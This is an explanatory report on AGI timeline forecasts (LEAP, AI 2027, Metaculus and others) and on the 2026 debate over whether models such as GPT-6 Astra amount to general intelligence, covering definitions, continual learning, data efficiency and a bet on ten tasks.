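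Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not an even chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057 if the curve is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

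The survey also came before most of the results of 2026, and one of its forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the timeline roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

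The forecasts later moved back. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the date forward to mid-2028.

Some newspapers got the size of the delay wrong. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the Guardian and others compared the most likely date in the old forecast with a median in the new one. The median can be much later than the most likely date if a forecaster thinks an event may take a very long time. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder, for example, gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, but did not reach 90% until October 2070.

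Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also show how such dates depend on uncertain inputs. Their simplest method uses how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that:

- programmers were working twice as fast with AI
- the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months
- an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20

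The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, as METR's second trial suggested for the developers who returned from the first, the date would be about a year later. METR thinks its estimate was too low, but Kokotajlo's estimate relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and programmers have previously overestimated how much AI speeds them up.

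Kokotajlo's overall median in August, which combined several methods, was November 2027. Three months later the team moved its forecasts again, mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, judging by an index of benchmark scores. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model.

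The update reports that all its contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down. This is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

METR's study is a weak basis for such precise dates. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the tests' difficulty. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change. If the true figure were 1.1, AI could hardly have caused a speedup of 1.7. The team's other methods mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several also used data from Anthropic.

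### Other forecasts in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed forecast in November. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

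The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from nearly 2,000 people. In February 2026, they gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, the site's median forecast was that AGI was 50 years away. The forecast date has since moved much closer, although it moved two years later in the year to February 2026.

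| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event and definition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus | AGI: a system that meets four set conditions | 50% by 2033 |
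| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI: better than top professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: more valuable to an AI company than all its human engineers | 50% by November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder, as above | 50% by January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder, as above | 50% by January 2030 |
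| November 2026 | *AI 2027* authors | Superhuman AI researcher: preferable to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | *AI 2027* authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Why the dates cannot be averaged

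These dates are for different events, so their average would not be a meaningful forecast. A person could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and full automation in 2040, because full automation also requires machines to do jobs such as plumbing.

Even surveys that use the same label can define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An AI that could do all but 5% of those tasks would meet that definition but not the AI Impacts one, which requires every task.

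The forecasts also depend on different conditions. The LEAP date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, while *AI 2027* assumes no deliberate slowdown. If a law delayed AI by ten years, that would not prove *AI 2027* wrong about what was technically possible.

LEAP's first survey included a question whose answers look like probabilities but are not. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. A forecaster who was certain that the outcome would fall halfway between slow and moderate might expect the panel to split evenly, and so answer 50% for each. Readers who took these answers as probabilities would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was very uncertain. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after critics pointed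 this out.

The answer options were another problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even the slowest-progress option described something close to AGI. People who expected much less progress had no suitable answer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made forecasts about several risks to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of these forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

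| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 9% chance do sometimes happen, but all four forecasts were wrong in the same direction. The same advances in language models lay behind all the results, so the four mistakes were not independent. The forecasters expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

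Forecasts for harder mathematics were further off. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 17 to install the wiring in a new house. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. AI did so in September 2026, less than a year after the report.

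The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of measurable AI progress in 2025, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress that year was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for tasks with a clear score, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will do whole jobs. The tournament results are also of little use in deciding whose forecasts to trust. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

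### Who answers and who benefits

People with strong views about AGI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes this criticism of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of the 170 respondents to that earlier survey, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and that group was the most likely to reply. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by describing their survey vaguely in the invitations and offering $50 to take part. They found no sign of a large bias, but 85% of the people they contacted did not respond.

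Company leaders have a financial interest in predicting early dates for general intelligence. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge offered the more innocent explanation that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. That would lead company staff to give earlier dates than academics even if everyone answered honestly.

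Forecasters outside the companies can have a stake too. Lifland and colleagues used their November update to call for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, and an early date makes that call more urgent. But they have published later dates when the evidence supported doing so, and have graded their own predictions, which is some reassurance.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction easier to test by defining more precisely what would count as success, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

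## Why researchers read the same evidence differently

In September 2026, two leaders of the AI industry said that AGI had arrived or nearly had. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date AGI's arrival to "about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Many researchers looked at the same results and disagreed, often for different reasons.

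### The claims of September and the replies

Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* that in April Brockman had put OpenAI 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

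In a September post, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared without hedging that AGI had arrived, but did not define it. In March he had used a modest definition, an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and had said that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention this definition. Nvidia also had money at stake. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra. This financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make Huang's claim false.

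ARC Prize, whose games supplied some of that evidence, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that it was AGI. A week after the release, the AGI Society, which is connected with an academic conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper objects that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test, and it warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do. For example, a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra formalised and checked it.

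Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions" in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the model Astra was faster but did nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how such models learn. Bach thinks a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

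No single new result would satisfy all these critics. A clear definition with a test would answer the AGI Society but would not show the creative spark Astra is looking for. A model that learned from one small library might impress Bach but still disappoint Goertzel.

### The argument in *Nature*

Seven months earlier, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego had argued in *Nature* that human-level AI already existed. They informally defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* explains that they wanted to judge machines the way people judge each other, from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains.

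Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the group's three levels of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert level: gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries

The group thought the leading models had reached the first two levels, and it did not require the third because so few people reach it. In an experiment published in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

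The group also argued that general intelligence requires neither a body nor independent goals. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, which did not make him less intelligent. An Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question.

In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied with an old thought experiment about a machine that only looks up its replies in a table. The table lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation, so the machine would pass any written test without being intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but the thought experiment still succeeds as an objection to the definition. It is a weaker reason to doubt existing models, because they have since solved problems whose answers nobody could have put in a table.

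Maudlin adds that people can infer intelligence from each other's behaviour partly because they know that other people work much as they do. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, describes a similar claim in a letter to *Nature*, that human minds and language models are not directly comparable.

*Nature* also published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who set out their case at more length online in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. There they argue that the San Diego group confused high test scores with the flexibility that AGI originally meant. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including new ones, without having any wider ability to reason.

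The critics' evidence about news sources is more useful. In a direct comparison, language models often rated the sources' reliability as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. A better test of behaviour would reveal that difference, so the finding is a stronger objection to the San Diego group's tests than to judging intelligence by behaviour. The critics also played down AI solutions to open problems in mathematics, partly because some of the problems were obscure, an objection that would not apply to a solution of the Riemann hypothesis.

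### Hassabis, Amodei and LeCun at Davos

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that the heads of rival laboratories were just as divided at the World Economic Forum in January. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, and listed the main gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning.

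LeCun went further and said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they have succeeded because "language is easy" compared with the physical world, where an intelligent agent must predict the consequences of its actions. His new company aims to build systems that learn from video to make such predictions about objects and concepts instead of individual pixels. Brockman, however, told Big Technology in April (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that they would reach AGI.

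### Which definition counts

Some of this disagreement is about the definition of general intelligence. The San Diego group compared AI with an individual person. Hassabis requires all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including those of the most creative scientists and artists, and no individual has all of those. A system that could do the work of a typical physicist, accountant or novelist would meet the San Diego group's standard but not Hassabis's.

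The lower standard is fair in that it requires no more of a machine than people expect of each other. But anyone asking whether AI could advance science without human help needs the higher standard, because an average person couldn't do that.

OpenAI has defined artificial general intelligence in two ways, and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that both definitions are flawed. One depends on "economically valuable work", but what counts as valuable varies with wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The other describes systems "generally smarter than humans" without specifying which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools.

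The consulting firm Forrester says that Astra meets the first stage of a definition it published in August 2025, before the model existed. Setting the definition beforehand is better than choosing one afterwards, but the first stage only requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. That leaves out most of what "general" usually means.

### Best results or dependable ones

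Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman had acknowledged in April that models were superhuman at some tasks and struggled with some basic ones, but he expected their weakest abilities to improve until AI could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

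Judging a system by its best results makes sense when someone can check them and failures have minor consequences. A correct proof is just as valuable if 1,000 attempts failed first. The system's worst results matter more when failures have serious consequences or are hard to notice. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg about asking GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, so a test that recorded only completion would count it as a success, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

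The San Diego group points out that people also make mistakes and have false memories. One Daily Nous reader answered that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are uncertain, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This difference can matter more than the error rate. Suppose one clerk gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong but flags 45 of those for checking, and another gets 20 wrong and flags none. Only five of the first clerk's mistakes reach customers, compared with 20 of the second's.

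### Where the system ends

Astra's near-perfect score in the ARC-AGI-3 games depended on OpenAI's memory tools, and researchers disagree about whether such tools are part of the intelligence being tested. Accountants aren't considered incompetent for needing notebooks and spreadsheets. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar point to Musser, that language models can call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

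How much credit a model deserves for succeeding with a tool depends partly on who supplied the tool, and when. If a programmer writes a maze solver and gives it to a model, the programmer deserves most of the credit for the model's success in mazes. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own solvers for each game as it played. Forrester treats this as evidence of general ability, since nobody had told Astra which programs to write. By the same reasoning, a model deserves more credit when its memory software works for any task than when the software was built for one set of games.

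### Learning on the job

Hassabis's list of gaps included continual learning, the ability to keep new knowledge and skills from experience after training ends. GPT-5 could not do this, so it scored zero for storing memories. Forrester declares that AGI is here but concedes that what Astra learns in a game "dies with the run".

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that language models' inability to learn on the job as people do was a main reason not to expect AGI soon. In Patel's view, people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they go. Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, tries to play from the notes. No student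 would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a related objection in an interview with Patel that year. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, when an intelligent agent should learn from what happens after it acts. Buntz quotes a message in which Sutton praised Marcus for recognising the limitations of language models early. Marcus presented this as a change of position, because Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that methods relying on computing power work best in the long run. But Sutton still wants machines to learn more from their own experience, while Marcus wants engineers to combine learning with explicit symbols.

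In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the goal is a system that learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He thinks critics are confusing this goal with one way of reaching it, storing memory in the model's parameters, which he calls a detail. He says that letting a model write notes for itself had got "unreasonably far", even with shorter contexts than people had thought necessary two years earlier.

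A long context window is the simplest substitute for lasting memory. Suppose an office worker reads and writes 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens. A window of a million tokens would hold everything from the past 25 working days. A model with such a window may therefore need no other memory for a short project, but in a job that lasts for years it would need a way to select what to keep.

Written notes can last as long as the job, but they contain only what the model selected and could put into words. Astra did much worse in the ARC-AGI-3 games when it had only its own notes, so they probably left out things it needed. Notes can also become a hindrance. Brockman says that OpenAI spent much of 2026 writing instructions for its models on how the company did things, and that several of these now make Astra perform worse. Astra finds better methods by itself, so somebody has to keep checking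 whether old instructions still apply.

A developer can collect records of a model's work, retrain the model to store what they teach in its parameters, and release the new version to every customer at once. No human profession can pass on experience so widely. But a model that has learned from thousands of companies does not necessarily know how any one of them works. Training a separate version for each company would require enough examples from that company, and training a network on new material can make it worse at old tasks.

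The Navier–Stokes proof shows how far the substitutes can go, since the agents that found it passed on their findings in writing. But mathematical findings are unusually easy to write down exactly, whereas a nurse who has learned to sense when a patient is about to get worse may be unable to explain how. The project also took less than four days.

Researchers could test Brockman's view by giving people and AI systems the same unfamiliar job for three months and measuring how much each improves after the first week. If AI systems with notes improve as much as people do, where their memory is stored matters little. Patel's objection holds if the systems stop improving after a few days while people continue. METR's newest tasks, which take people about a working week, are too short to test this. Patel's newer forecast of expert-level AI by 2030 implies that developers will have solved the problem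 or worked around it by then.

### Learning from few examples

Data efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience, is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Early game-playing systems had very little of it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, began by learning from 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes each, those games would take more than 18 years to play without a break. Elisa Freschi, commenting on the Daily Nous article, notes that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data a language model is trained on. Freschi takes this to suggest that the child is recognising patterns while the model depends on sheer quantity.

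The San Diego group replied that a slow learner can still be intelligent. A chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays just as well as one who reached it in a year. This is true of chess because its rules stay the same. If the rules changed every two years, the slow learner would never become a master. Many jobs are more like chess with changing rules, because laws, products and colleagues change.

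Sharing also makes inefficient training less of a handicap. A developer needs to train a model only once for every copy to have the skill, whereas each new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning. Sharing helps with skills that many customers want and for which plenty of data exist, but not with a disease that only 50 people have ever had or a company's new product in its first week.

Astra usually needed fewer actions in the games than the human baseline, which complicates the criticism. No other result has come closer to the human-like learning efficiency that ARC Prize requires of an AGI. But Bach's complaint was about everything that went into the model before it played the games, which the number of actions does not measure.

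Both sides are therefore partly right. A modern model needs vast amounts of data to train, but it can then learn some new tasks very quickly. For most users, only the quick learning matters, provided the model can retain what it learns. Here, data efficiency and continual learning become the same problem. If developers could train a model's parameters on a few dozen examples as effectively as the model learns from them in its context, they could retrain it every night on one company's work, and there would be little reason to call it inexperienced.

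### Beyond mathematics and code

Optimists expect the methods that worked in mathematics and programming to work elsewhere. One of Brockman's reasons is that Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Earlier models usually needed a custom connection to each program, and many programs had none. Astra avoids that obstacle, but a model that can open an accounting program may still be unable to determine whether an unusual expense is legitimate.

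Hassabis distinguishes proving conjectures from the "much harder" task of coming up with important new ones. The proofs of autumn 2026 were the first kind of work, because people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem long before. The proofs still exceeded what many sceptics expected, and nobody has shown that proposing problems requires an entirely different ability.

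Astra's play also counts against part of LeCun's argument. In January he said that current systems could not build a world model that predicts what will happen next. In September, ARC Prize credited Astra with building such a model for unfamiliar games. But the games have exact rules, and LeCun's main concern was the physical world. Domestic robots, one of his examples, remain a fair challenge.

Amodei's prediction about "the work of software developers" has a deadline of January 2027. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was close if the phrase means writing code. But the prediction looks likely to fail if the work includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. Brockman says that software engineers are working harder than ever because they now manage AI agents.

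Halperin suggests looking at interest rates for signs of wider change. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%, but they are far below that. Halperin also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. However, investors may be wrong, and growth also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, so the rates are better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI can do.

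### Moving goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Forrester says critics, including Marcus, keep moving the definition of AGI closer to superintelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say enthusiasts have weakened the definition from flexible competence in new situations to good scores on standard tests. Both complaints have some historical basis. Musser recalls that researchers used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after every advance, as with chess and Go, and notes that many people now use "AGI" to mean something smarter than any human.

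The best guide to whether people changed their standards after a result is what they said before it. ARC Prize announced in March that a perfect score in its games would not prove AGI, and repeated this in September. Hassabis asked for original conjectures eight months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The look-up table argument is much older than language models. Marcus published a list of ten tasks at the end of 2024, before the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues came out. Forrester notes that Marcus helped develop that definition and then turned to his stricter list, but Marcus could also have rejected Huang's claim using the definition alone, since a system without lasting memory does not meet it.

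Critics sometimes have good reasons to abandon a test that a machine has passed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Goostman could do almost nothing else, so the test had failed to measure what people thought it measured. That reasoning does not apply to Astra, which did well in the games and in much else. A critic who now dismisses the games altogether should explain what a better test would contain and what result would change their mind.

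### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, have made their disagreement testable with a bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, and the loser gives money to charity. According to Roytburg, the tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. The AGI Society says the two regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

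A short news summary, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten. Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count is not neutral, and it came before the models and proofs of the following months. The video game task may be the closest of the three. Astra learned ARC Prize's small games quickly, but a commercial game can have moving three-dimensional scenes, a story and dozens of hours of play.

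The bet improves on the exchange between Huang and Marcus because it has a list of tasks, a pass mark and a date, but people could still dispute the result. Judges must decide whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. They may also have to decide whether one system must do all eight tasks or several systems can share them. The AGI Society raised the same issue when it objected to combining the achievements of Astra and OpenAI's internal model.

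Forrester's complaint about the tasks is partly justified, since very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. If three or more of the ten tasks require talent that rare, almost everyone would fail the test. Passing would then be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing would be only weak evidence against it. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI system managed only seven tasks by the deadline, even though the system might have done better than most people.
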